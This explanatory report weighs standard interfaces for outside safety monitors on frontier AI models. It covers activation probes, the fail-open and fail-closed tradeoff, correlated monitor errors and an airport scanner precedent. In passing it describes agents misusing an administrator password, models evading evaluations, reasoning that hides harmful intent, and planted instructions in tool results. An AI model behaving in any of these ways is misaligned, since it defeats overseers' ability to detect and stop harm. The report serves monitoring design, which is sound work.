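# Open interfaces for independent safety monitors in frontier AI deployments

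## Where a safety monitor can connect to a deployed AI model

A safety monitor is software that inspects what an AI system receives, produces or computes, and flags or blocks whatever it classes as unsafe. Companies that run frontier models, the most advanced AI models, attach several monitors to each one. Usually the same company trains the model, writes the monitors and operates both. The open question is whether these companies should instead offer standard connection points, so that other organisations' monitors can inspect a model's inputs, its outputs and the numbers it computes in between. This could create competition among monitor makers, give customers more choice and provide a check that does not depend on trusting the developer. It would also give outside software access to users' data and some power over a live service, which could lead to leaks, failures and manipulation.

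A pre-release test puts a fixed version of a model through chosen tasks and ends with a result, while a monitor stays connected and works on whatever real users send. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable pre-release testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Some failures also depend on situations that no tester thought to set up. OpenAI's alignment blog calls these "unknown unknowns" that surface only in the full range of real use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes the company's account of an internal model that worked alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what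 it had observed, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. An outside monitor needs a continuous connection rather than access only for the length of a test, so much depends on where it connects.

### One request, from prompt to log

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find out why last night's backup failed and fix it. An AI agent is a model that can operate software tools as well as write text.

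The system can run an input check before the text reaches the model. This check can use the engineer's message, the standing instructions of whoever set up the agent, the earlier conversation, any attached files and perhaps the account's history. A monitor here can refuse a request before the model does any computation on it, although there is nothing to refuse in this case. Input checks can miss a malicious user who splits a request into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes this gap for monitors that use a language model as the classifier.

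The model then processes the text and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it reads or writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. A monitor with access to them can raise an alarm while the model is still processing the prompt, before it starts to answer.

Many models next write out intermediate reasoning. In this example, the model might write that the backup account lacks a permission, that a configuration file contains the administrator's password, and that it will log in with that password. This is the first readable sign of trouble, and a monitor could halt the agent before it acts. But reasoning text is useful to a monitor only if it reflects what the model computes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that hides harmful intent. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’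 Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved the performance of Astra, an OpenAI model, also leaves less of its "thinking" open to view.

The model then issues a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and the exact command to run. A monitor at this point can inspect the action itself, such as an administrator login, a permission change or a backup restart. This is the last point at which a monitor can prevent harm from that step rather than only report it. The tool's result returns to the model as new text, and the cycle of computation, reasoning and tool call repeats many times in a long task. The returned text needs its own check because a web page or file can contain instructions that a third party planted to hijack the agent.

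Finally, the agent tells the engineer that the backup works again and that a permission was missing. An output check reads this reply and can withhold or alter it. This is a natural place to stop text that is itself dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, but the reply here is true and harmless.

The last connection point is the stored log of the whole session. A monitor that reads logs can compare thousands of sessions and find patterns that no single request would show, such as an agent using the administrator's password every week, but it cannot undo actions already taken. Keeping logs also raises privacy concerns, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, because users may not want the company to store their conversations.

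A monitor with access only to the engineer's message and the final reply would have passed this session as clean, however good its classifier. Evidence of the borrowed password appears only at the points between the two, and in the log if it includes those points.

### Activations and probes

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of processing stages called layers, each of which adds to the vector. The values after a given layer are the activations for that token at that layer, so there is one vector for every combination of token and layer. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model far smaller than today's frontier models, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A prompt of 64 tokens therefore produces 64 × 12 = 768 vectors, or almost 590,000 numbers in all.

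Taken one by one, these numbers mean little to a human reader. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property from them. To train one, researchers run labelled texts through the model (requests for help with a cyberattack, say, and ordinary programming questions), save the activations, and adjust the probe's weights until its scores separate the two groups. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind does this for its Gemini models, using a layer from the middle of the stack. The simplest design they consider, the linear probe, gives each token a weighted sum:

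token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The x values are the d numbers in the token's vector, and the w values are the probe's weights, which are the same for every token. The probe averages the token scores over the text, adds a constant, converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the text if that value exceeds a threshold. For example, if the text is a single token with the vector (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and the constant is zero, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which converts to about 0.75. The probe would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

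Lowering the threshold makes the monitor flag a larger share of harmful cases (the detection rate), but also a larger share of harmless ones (the false-alarm rate). If an outside organisation supplies a probe but lets the developer set the threshold, the developer therefore controls much of the decision about which cases are flagged.

Probes add little to the cost of running a model because the model has already computed the activations they read. A second language model that reads every conversation can double the cost of the service if it is about as capable as the first, as Kramár and colleagues point out. But probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model, though this can be quick, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An outside developer can offer the same text monitor to customers of several AI companies, but to make probes it needs access to the inside of each model,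 and again after each update. Newer methods read activations in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a method that translates them into sentences.

To get activations out of a running model, the operator installs a hook, a defined point in the running system where outside software receives data and may return a decision. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that places hooks on a model's layers and passes the activations to whatever probes the operator has chosen. To save hardware, the software that serves a model processes many users' requests in a single pass, so one block of activations mixes rows from different people, and the arrangement changes at every step. The library works out at each step which row belongs to which request.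 An operator would need to do this sorting before offering activations to outsiders through any interface, or a monitor working for one customer could receive another customer's data.

### What a monitor reads, what it may do and who controls it

What data a monitor receives, what actions it can take, and who builds and runs it are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

OpenAI monitors its own most capable models at more than one point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small classifiers that read the activations at every token the model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. These examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity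 if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

This system reads nearly everything, its most serious alerts lead to a pause through human staff, and the developer owns all of it. But who owns a monitor does not determine what it can read or what power it has. A customer could run a monitor that reads only final replies and can block any of them, while an independent body could read activations but have no power except to report. Different organisations can also build and run the same monitor. For example, an outside firm might write a probe that the developer runs in its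 own data centre, so that no user data leave the building. The firm would then depend on the developer to run the probe as agreed and pass on what it finds.

A monitor with the least power can only read and record. Others may also flag a case for a person to look at, or block it, for example by withholding a reply, refusing a tool call or ending the session. The system waits for a blocking monitor's decision before it continues. A reviewing monitor reads records after the event, so it cannot stop what it reads about, though its alarm may lead someone to stop later actions.

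Khatri warns that with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, pausing for one probe's verdict can hold up every request in the same batch, including other users'. Reviewing monitors avoid this only if they keep pace with the model. In one trial, Khatri attached a deliberately slow reviewing probe to GPT-2. The probe took about twice as long to process each activation as the model took to generate each token. When the system discarded activations the probe had no time for, the model kept its speed but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 activations. When the system kept every activation, the probe missed none but the model's output speed fell by 53%. The trial used a small model on a laptop, so the figures are a poor guide to performance in a data centre, but a monitor that can't keep up will lose data or slow the service on any hardware.

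A blocking monitor may also give no answer because it has crashed or the network is down. The system must then either let the action proceed (fail open) or stop it (fail closed). Khatri considers failing open suitable for quality monitors, and failing closed suitable for safety checks where unchecked output would be worse than output cut short. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch over the company's research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch fails closed, so output also stops if the switch itself goes down.

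Choosing between failing closed and failing open is harder when the monitor belongs to an outside supplier. If the system fails closed, an outage at the supplier shuts down the AI service. If it fails open, anyone who can overload the supplier's servers can switch the monitor off. A developer with its own monitors faces the same choice but controls both ends of the connection.

### What a standard interface consists of

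An interface becomes a standard when both sides, and anyone who joins later, agree on five things in advance. Undercurrent's configuration file happens to contain a version of each.

| Part | What the two sides agree on | In Undercurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Data format | What the monitor receives, and in what form | The layers, the type of activation and the token positions |
| Call | When the system contacts the monitor | At every token and layer that matches the request |
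| Reply | Which answers the monitor may give | Continue, flag or abort |
| Time limit | How long the system waits | Set by the operator; 250 milliseconds in one example |
| Error rule | What happens when no answer comes | Continue (fail open) or abort (fail closed) |

Undercurrent is one library's format and not yet a standard. vLLM's official extension points give outside software only the model's final scores for the next token. To reach the activations, Khatri had to use undocumented internals that vLLM's developers may change at any time, so the library supports only one minor version of vLLM. A standard would commit the operator to keeping the connection working through updates. It would also let a customer replace one monitor with another without rebuilding the system around it.

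A company can publish its interface format so that anyone can build a monitor for it, but connect only organisations that it or a public body has vetted. How open access should be probably depends on where the monitor connects. A customer that puts an outside filter on replies to its own staff is sharing text it already holds, so it has little need for anyone's permission. The case for vetting is much stronger when a monitor reads the model's activations on every user's requests, because it then has access to the model's internal workings and to the data of people who never chose the monitor.

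## What a second, independent monitor adds in theory

A company that already runs its own monitors would connect an outside one to catch what its own miss. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much more the outside monitor would catch and how many false alarms it would add.

### Two monitors on ten million requests

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor flags 80% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 80 harmful requests, misses 20, and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful.

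Suppose the operator adds a second monitor with the same two rates, and the two monitors' errors are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. If the operator accepts a flag from either monitor, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The pair catches 96 of the 100 harmful requests, but false alarms rise to about 20,000 a day. If the operator requires both monitors to flag a request, false alarms fall to about 10 a day, but the pair catches only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of harmful requests, fewer than a single monitor would.

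Acting on a flag from either monitor works well in a first stage that passes cases on for a closer look, as OpenAI's activation classifiers do. Requiring both monitors to flag makes more sense when the result is cutting off a user's session, since thousands of wrong decisions a day would make the service unusable.

The operator could also avoid the expense of a second monitor by lowering the threshold on its existing one until that monitor alone raised 20,000 false alarms. A second monitor is worth its cost only if the pair catches more than the existing monitor would at that lower threshold.

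### When both miss the same requests

Real monitors may well find the same requests difficult. Let p be the share of harmful requests that each monitor misses, and r the correlation between their misses. At r = 0 the misses are independent, and at r = 1 the monitors miss exactly the same requests. The probability that both miss a harmful request is

p² + rp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. It equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of both monitors' misses, each of which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a general version that allows the two error rates to differ.

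If each monitor misses 20% of harmful requests (p = 0.2) and the correlation between their misses is r = 0.5, the probability that both miss a harmful request is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. The pair then catches 88% of harmful requests, compared with 96% if the misses were independent. The second monitor adds (1 − r) × p(1 − p) to the detection rate, which for p = 0.2 is 16 percentage points at r = 0 and nothing at r = 1.

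False alarms can overlap too. The table applies a correlation of 0.5 to both kinds of error.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | False alarms a day, about |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 80 | 10,000 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 96 | 20,000 |
| Either may flag, r = 0.5 | 88 | 15,000 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 64 | 10 |
| Both must flag, r = 0.5 | 72 | 5,000 |

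The largest change is in false alarms when both monitors must flag. Two independent monitors would almost never raise the same false alarm by chance, so even a slight shared tendency to misfire on the same inputs would cause more of these alarms than chance does. A correlation of 0.01 between the monitors' false alarms would raise the daily number from 10 to about 110.

A weak second monitor can therefore add more than a strong one if its errors overlap less with the first monitor's, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a second monitor's value. If the second monitor catches only half of the harmful requests but its errors are independent of the first's, the pair catches 90%, compared with 88% for two equally good monitors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

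### Measured overlap in programs and language models

Software engineers faced this question decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and a vote determines the output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared their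 outputs with those of a well-tested 28th program.

The programs were very reliable: six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independent failures would have. Eight programs failed together on each of two cases. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities. This suggests that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places.

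Their counts also show that a second program was usually right where the first was wrong, despite shared faults. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while two programs, averaged over all possible pairs, failed on the same case about 13 times in a million. If their failures had been independent, two programs would have failed together less than once in a million.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

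Language models from different companies may have more in common than the students' programs did, because their makers can draw on the same training data and designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If the same holds for monitors, their errors will overlap more as they improve.

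*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.39. A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, which here is 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on less than one item on average.

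A majority vote among models with correlated errors can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a legal test, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A monitoring system that lets any monitor flag a case can act on a lone correct flag that a majority vote would discard, but it also acts on every lone false alarm.

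Buying from a different company helps somewhat. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured errors on a mix of tests and found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different ones. Chen also warns against using correlations between pairs to judge a large group. In a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The observed figure rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that an operator with many monitors should measure how often all of them fail at once.

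The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues is closer to monitoring. They had 15 open-weight (downloadable) models judge the same true and false claims, and compared the models' text answers with probes on their activations. On average, both text answers in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while both probes in a pair accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell by only about one percentage point. With the other type, that share did not fall.

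In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that seven safeguards around one model did not fail independently, though much of the overlap in their failures arose because some harmful tasks were easier to get past any defence.

Most of the correlations between models lie between about 0.25 and 0.5. In the worked example, the pair would then detect between 88% and 92% of harmful requests, so the second monitor would catch roughly half of the 20 that the first missed. Gorbett and colleagues similarly found that the second probe disagreed, on average, with about two-fifths of the better probe's errors. These figures come mostly from exam questions and reading tasks. The monitors' errors could overlap more in a live service, where some users search for requests that every monitor will miss.

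An operator can measure part of the overlap between two models' errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. To use it on safety monitors, an operator would need pairs of requests in which exactly one is harmful.

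An outside firm's monitor may make the same errors as the developer's if both classifiers are built from the same open-weight model and public examples. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) raises this problem for robots and calls for measures of how much failure risk a safeguard shares with the system it checks.

Separate ownership protects against a failure that the formula leaves out. A developer that ignores alarms, or sets alarm thresholds too high to save money, weakens all its own monitors at once, even if they make different errors. An outside monitor can still raise the alarm, as long as it keeps receiving data and its income does not depend on pleasing the developer.

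### Lock-in and modular design

Open interfaces could also change what monitors cost and how quickly they improve. A buyer faces switching costs when it has made an investment in one supplier that it would have to repeat with another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes how sellers compete for new customers with low prices, then charge more once those customers are locked in, as when a cheap printer needs expensive ink. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later overcharge. Klemperer thinks it usually doesn't, partly because sellers with locked-in customers have less reason to cut prices and new firms find it harder to enter. He adds that there is little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits.

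Some companies make their products incompatible on purpose. Gillette repeatedly changed the design of its razors to stop other manufacturers from selling blades that fitted them. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour policies that encourage compatible products.

If a developer's model comes with a built-in monitor and no hook for any other, a business that has built its work around that model must change models to get a different monitor, much as airports depended on their scanner makers for detection software. A hook would let the business buy a monitor separately. If an outside text monitor worked with several companies' models, a customer could also change models and keep its own rules and review procedures. Activation probes offer less freedom because each is specific to one model.

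In a modular industry, products that work together connect through public interfaces that every maker can use on equal terms. *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) gives the personal computer as an example. IBM had kept the interfaces inside its large computers secret, but it gave its personal computer an open design. Specialists could then enter the market with a single component, such as a modem or a hard disk, and components improved rapidly while prices fell. Makers of safety monitors could specialise in the same way, for instance in biological weapons or bank fraud, without having to build a frontier model first.

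It doesn't follow that governments should require hooks. Farrell and Weiser describe an argument that even a monopolist will open its product when openness is efficient. Suppose games add $100 to the value of a console when outside firms compete to make them, but only $70 when the console's maker controls the games market. If the maker takes over that market and earns $20 per user from games, it must cut the console's price by $30, so it loses $10 per user. By this reasoning, AI developers will offer hooks once customers value outside monitors enough.

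Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions, including bargaining problems, incompetent incumbents and regulated prices. If a regulator caps the price of the console, for example, the maker can't charge more for it when the games improve, so it has more reason to profit from games instead. The argument also leaves out benefits that customers don't pay for, which is a problem for safety. If a monitor stops an AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers, the hospital benefits even though it isn't the developer's customer. A developer that looked only at its sales would therefore open its model to outside monitors less than the public would want.

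A government that required hooks would have to make many decisions that a voluntary offer leaves to the developer. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, lists the choices: where outsiders get access, which outsiders get it, on what technical and commercial terms, and at what price.

### What developers can reply

A developer can argue that it is best placed to monitor its own model, because it can study the model during training and have a new probe ready before each version goes live. The arithmetic gives this some support. If close tuning cuts the monitor's miss rate from 20% to 10%, that monitor alone catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests with about 10,000 false alarms. Two untuned monitors with a correlation of 0.5 catch 88 with about 15,000. The results of Gorbett and colleagues also give the argument some support, since accuracy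 accounted for the probes' advantage and mixing model families achieved little.

Still, a developer can both tune its own monitor and connect an outside one. Adding an outside monitor that misses 20% of cases would raise the tuned monitor's detection rate from 90% to 98% if the two monitors' errors were independent, but only to 92% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. As the developer's monitor improves, an outside monitor has to differ more from it to be worth connecting.

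Developers can also object that a fixed interface would hold back changes in design. Farrell and Weiser accept that innovation sometimes requires a new interface, and that an industry that relies on open standards can be slow to adopt one. Klemperer observes that agreement on a standard can be "painfully slow" when the parties want different outcomes. AI models change quickly, including in the parts that matter most to monitors. A standard that required readable reasoning text, for instance, could hinder techniques like the one in OpenAI's Astra, which leaves less of that text visible. People who worry about oversight might welcome that restriction. The objection is much weaker for prompts, replies and tool calls, because developers already publish formats for these so that customers can use their models.

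Responsibility is a harder problem. When one company supplies both the model and the monitor, it controls the quality of both, and customers know whom to blame. With two suppliers, each can blame the other for a harmful request that got through, and each may put less effort into its own monitor because it relies on the other's. If the system blocks a request only when both monitors flag it, a miss by the outside firm's monitor can let through a harmful request that the developer's monitor flagged. If either monitor can block a request alone, the outside firm can interrupt the service, and customers will complain to the developer. A contract can assign liability for each of these cases, but only if the logs record what each monitor received and returned.

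Network owners have exaggerated such risks before. Farrell and Weiser recount how AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, opposed the Hush-A-Phone, a rubber cup that fitted onto a handset to keep out background noise. The Federal Communications Commission agreed with AT&T in 1955 that the cup would harm the telephone system, but an appeals court overturned the decision. In 1968 the commission allowed customers to connect any device that didn't harm the network. AT&T then insisted on special protective equipment between its lines and other companies' devices, which an internal AT&T report called a "redundant, artificial, and economic barrier". A monitor that can halt an AI service could do far more damage than a Hush-A-Phone, so developers would have good reason to set technical conditions for connecting one. The telephone case is a reason to let someone other than the developer judge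 whether those conditions are necessary.

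## How airport scanners were opened to outside software

Since 2010 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers and their luggage, has been trying to separate detection software from the scanners that run it. Airport scanners pose much the same problem as AI models with built-in monitors. One company makes the machine and the software that flags possible threats, so a customer that wants better detection has to wait for that company to supply it.

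Andrew Cox, a former TSA employee working at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, led the main attempt to change this. "Only existing vendors can develop ways to address new threats," he said in Sandia Lab News' *Opening architecture to make air travel safer and easier*. TSA's machines were too rigid to adapt to new kinds of attack, so the agency added procedures instead. It made passengers take off their shoes after a terrorist hid a bomb in his, and limited liquids and gels after plotters turned to liquid explosives.

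### The closed scanner

A baggage scanner has three main parts: a sensor that X-rays the bag, a detection algorithm that searches the resulting image for threats, and a screen that shows the officer the image and any alarms. Simpler machines produce flat images, while computed tomography (CT) machines X-ray the bag from many angles to build a three-dimensional image. In a closed scanner, one company makes all three parts, and they exchange data in formats that only its software can read. *Open Threat Assessment Platform (OTAP)* (Cox, 2016) describes how the Rapiscan 620DV, a checkpoint X-ray machine, stored images in Rapiscan's own file type. Cox's team had to work with the company to convert them before anyone else's algorithm could use them.

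TSA said in a 2014 investment plan that it had to "depend solely on the equipment manufacturer" and existing contracts for upgrades to software or components. TSA's *Open Threat Assessment Platform Industry Briefing* (2016) quotes the plan.

Cox also argued that detection would improve faster if software and hardware were separate. An integrated machine improves only as fast as its slowest part, whereas with separate software, detection can improve as fast as programmers can write new algorithms and find data to train them on. One of his colleagues at Sandia expected updates every few months.

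### The parts of the open design

Sandia's Open Threat Assessment Platform started with an image format called DICOS and added a software library, a database of bag scans and a tool for scoring algorithms.

DICOS began with a research project at Battelle, an American research organisation, which found in 2006 that it couldn't compare X-ray images from different makers' scanners. Hospitals had already solved a similar problem with DICOM, a common format for medical images. Battelle proposed adapting DICOM for security, and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the work. Battelle completed the first version of DICOS in 2010, and the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA then took it over.

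The first version covered CT and flat X-ray images and set a common format for threat detection reports, according to Security Magazine. An outside algorithm needs the image formats to read a scan and the report format to return an answer that the rest of the system can use. The current edition, NEMA's *Digital Imaging and Communications in Security (DICOS) Information Object Definitions (IODs)* (2024), adds data on materials and on the chemical signatures that trace detectors pick up, among other things.

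To make the format easier to adopt, Stratovan, a small Californian company, wrote a free software kit under a TSA contract. Its founder wanted a scanner maker's programmers to be able to comply with the standard in a week or two (Wiley, 2017, *Stratovan's Perspective and Recent Involvement as a 3rd Party*). He counted 89 users from 44 security companies who had downloaded the kit by June 2017. The downloads show interest in the format, but a company could download the kit and keep selling closed machines.

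DICOS describes the data, and the Open Platform Software Library moves it between the scanner and outside algorithms. The library connects the maker's control software, which still runs the machine, to any algorithms, screens or extra sensors the customer has added. In the 2016 briefing, TSA listed sample commands for a prototype, including Get_image(), Annotate_image() and Stop_belt(). Software with access only to the annotation command could flag a bag, but it would also need the command to stop the belt in order to block one.

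The library's designers modeled it on the IBM personal computer, whose open design Farrell and Weiser credit with bringing specialist firms into the computer industry. In a personal computer, a printer or hard disk is a separate component with a known job and a known connection. The library divides airport screening into "roles" in the same way. For each role, the designers specify what it does, what data it takes in and gives out, and how fast it must work. Wiley explains that the library treats everything inside a role as a black box. A company can therefore keep its algorithm secret and still check that it works with the rest of the system before sending it for official certification.

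The library's interfaces are open, but its code is closed. The US government owns what Sandia and its contractors develop, and keeps tight control over changes. Cox thought a common standard had to be "market-neutral", which was one reason for putting a government laboratory in charge. But Stratovan, which wrote most of the library's main code, also develops a detection algorithm that would connect to the library. Sandia's neutral review of the code reduces this conflict of interest, but Stratovan's engineers still know the interface better than any competitor's. A firm that wrote the interface for AI monitors while selling its own monitor would have the same advantage.

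TSA, which buys the scanners, also controls changes to the standard. According to its notice *Transportation Security Administration’s Open Architecture Initiatives* (2023, updated 2024), scanner makers and other companies can request the software kits and suggest new features. A TSA committee then decides which suggestions go into later versions.

### Bag scans for training and testing

A software company can't easily buy explosives, pack them in suitcases and scan them, so Sandia and TSA built a database of scans that developers could use to train their algorithms. Each entry holds a scan in DICOS format, a barcoded list of the bag's contents, details of the machine, and markings showing where any threat is. TSA's *Open Threat Assessment Platform (OTAP)* (2018) explains that the agency obscured the size and type of each threat to avoid problems with classified information. TSA intended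 to share the scans only with developers it had vetted.

By May 2019 the team had 1,500 threat scans, made on machines from two manufacturers, and about 33,000 scans of ordinary travellers' carry-on bags, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Open Threat Assessment Platform* (2019). The threat scans help an algorithm detect more explosives, and the ordinary bags help it raise fewer false alarms. Annotators had marked the explosives point by point in three dimensions, but labelling was slow and they had finished only about 12,000 of the ordinary bags.

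The same team said the main obstacle to better algorithms was a lack of large, high-quality datasets rather than a lack of machine-learning skills. It planned to combine the ordinary bag scans with each traveller's age, gender, risk score and flight details, but without information that would identify the person. If data is also the main obstacle for AI monitors, a developer that offers a hook but no labelled examples of harmful use will give outsiders little to work with. Those examples, like the traveller data, can be sensitive.

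Sandia's scoring tool runs several outside algorithms on the same stored scans and compares their answers with the markings. Developers can get results within a day and don't need a scanner. The designers' aims included common measures of accuracy, common timing and support for any programming language, according to slides published by ALERT, a security research centre at Northeastern University. The designers tried an early version on standard image programs that find corners and changes in contrast, which tested the scoring but not the detection of explosives.

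The designers left open the question of how to "securely execute someone else's executables." A malicious program could copy the scans or interfere with the scoring. The designers were considering whether to put the tool on the web, give it to developers or keep it inside the government. An AI company that runs outsiders' probes on its servers would face the same risk, with users' conversations in place of bag scans.

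### One bag, from belt to officer

Suppose a traveller's bag contains a laptop with a thin sheet of explosive taped to it. As in a closed machine, the CT scanner's own sensor measures the bag and the maker's software builds a three-dimensional image. A converter then translates the image into DICOS format, and the library passes it to an outside algorithm. The library can also pass on the traveller's risk score, so the system can choose a different algorithm for higher-risk travellers.

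Stratovan's algorithm, for example, divides the image into fragments, divides those into smaller ones, and runs detection on every fragment. The sheet might look like part of the laptop at first and stand out only after a further division. The algorithm then returns a threat detection report, and the library sends it to the officer's screen, which marks the suspicious area. The officer looks at the image and decides whether to search the bag.

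The officer's findings can be used to label the stored scan. Developers can train a better algorithm on labeled scans, and TSA can then install it without replacing the machine.

The design covers most of what Undercurrent's configuration file sets for an AI model. DICOS defines the format of the data and of the reply, the library handles the call, and each role has a required speed. The rule for errors matters less at an airport than in an AI service. If an algorithm crashes, an officer can still study the image or open the bag, though the queue gets longer. An AI service with millions of requests a day has no one to read each request when a monitor fails.

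### The airports' own document

TSA buys scanners for airports across the United States, but elsewhere airports often buy their own. In July 2020 a group of these airports published a document on open architecture, a design whose published formats and interfaces let parts from different makers work together. Heathrow Airport and Avinor, which runs most of Norway's airports, prepared it. ACI Europe's *Regulators and Airport Operators join forces to promote Open Architecture* (2020), a press release from the European airports' association, reports support from regulators and airport operators in Europe, North America, the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East.

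The document describes three ways to run a detection algorithm:

| Arrangement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's algorithm on the maker's machine | One company is responsible for the result | The airport depends on the maker for upgrades |
| An outsider's algorithm on the maker's machine | Scans stay on the machine | A fault in the outside program could disrupt the scanner |
| An outsider's algorithm on a separate system | The airport can update it without touching the scanner | Scans must cross a network, which can fail or leak |

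An AI company has the same three options for its monitors. TSA has since moved towards the separate system. Defense Daily reports a plan to pay Stratovan to extend the library so that it can support outside algorithms on a "Threat Recognition Server" and connect them to a common screen for officers.

The document also allows an airport to run several algorithms at once. In a laboratory demonstration that TSA (2024) describes, engineers combined algorithms from scanner makers and outside companies to look for explosives, firearms and other threats. If two algorithms look for the same explosive, the airport has to decide whether one alarm is enough for a search, which is the same trade-off an operator faces with two AI monitors. If one looks for explosives and the other for guns, the airport has little to decide, because each must be able to raise an alarm alone. The same would apply to specialised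 AI monitors.

Under the document, an airport can connect any algorithm that is compatible with the interface, but a regulator must approve the algorithm, whoever wrote it, before the airport can rely on it. If regulators had to test every algorithm on every type of machine, four algorithms and five types of machine would require 20 sets of tests, and each update to an algorithm would require five more. Tests of AI monitors would have to be repeated more often, because developers release new models much more often than airports buy new scanners.

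The document also covers data ownership, because a published format makes a scan readable without giving anyone the right to read it. A scanner maker that owned the scans its machines produced could fully adopt DICOS and still refuse to share the scans with a competitor. The same dispute could arise over an AI model's activations, which the developer's hardware computes from a customer's text.

There are also 18 cybersecurity requirements. Airports had reason to worry about security even before they opened scanners to outside software. A presentation published by ALERT criticised scanner makers for default passwords, vulnerable operating systems and missing encryption. These weaknesses become more dangerous once a scanner exchanges data with other companies' software. Sandia's team assumed that hackers would attack its platform persistently, and planned code reviews and regular penetration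 tests.

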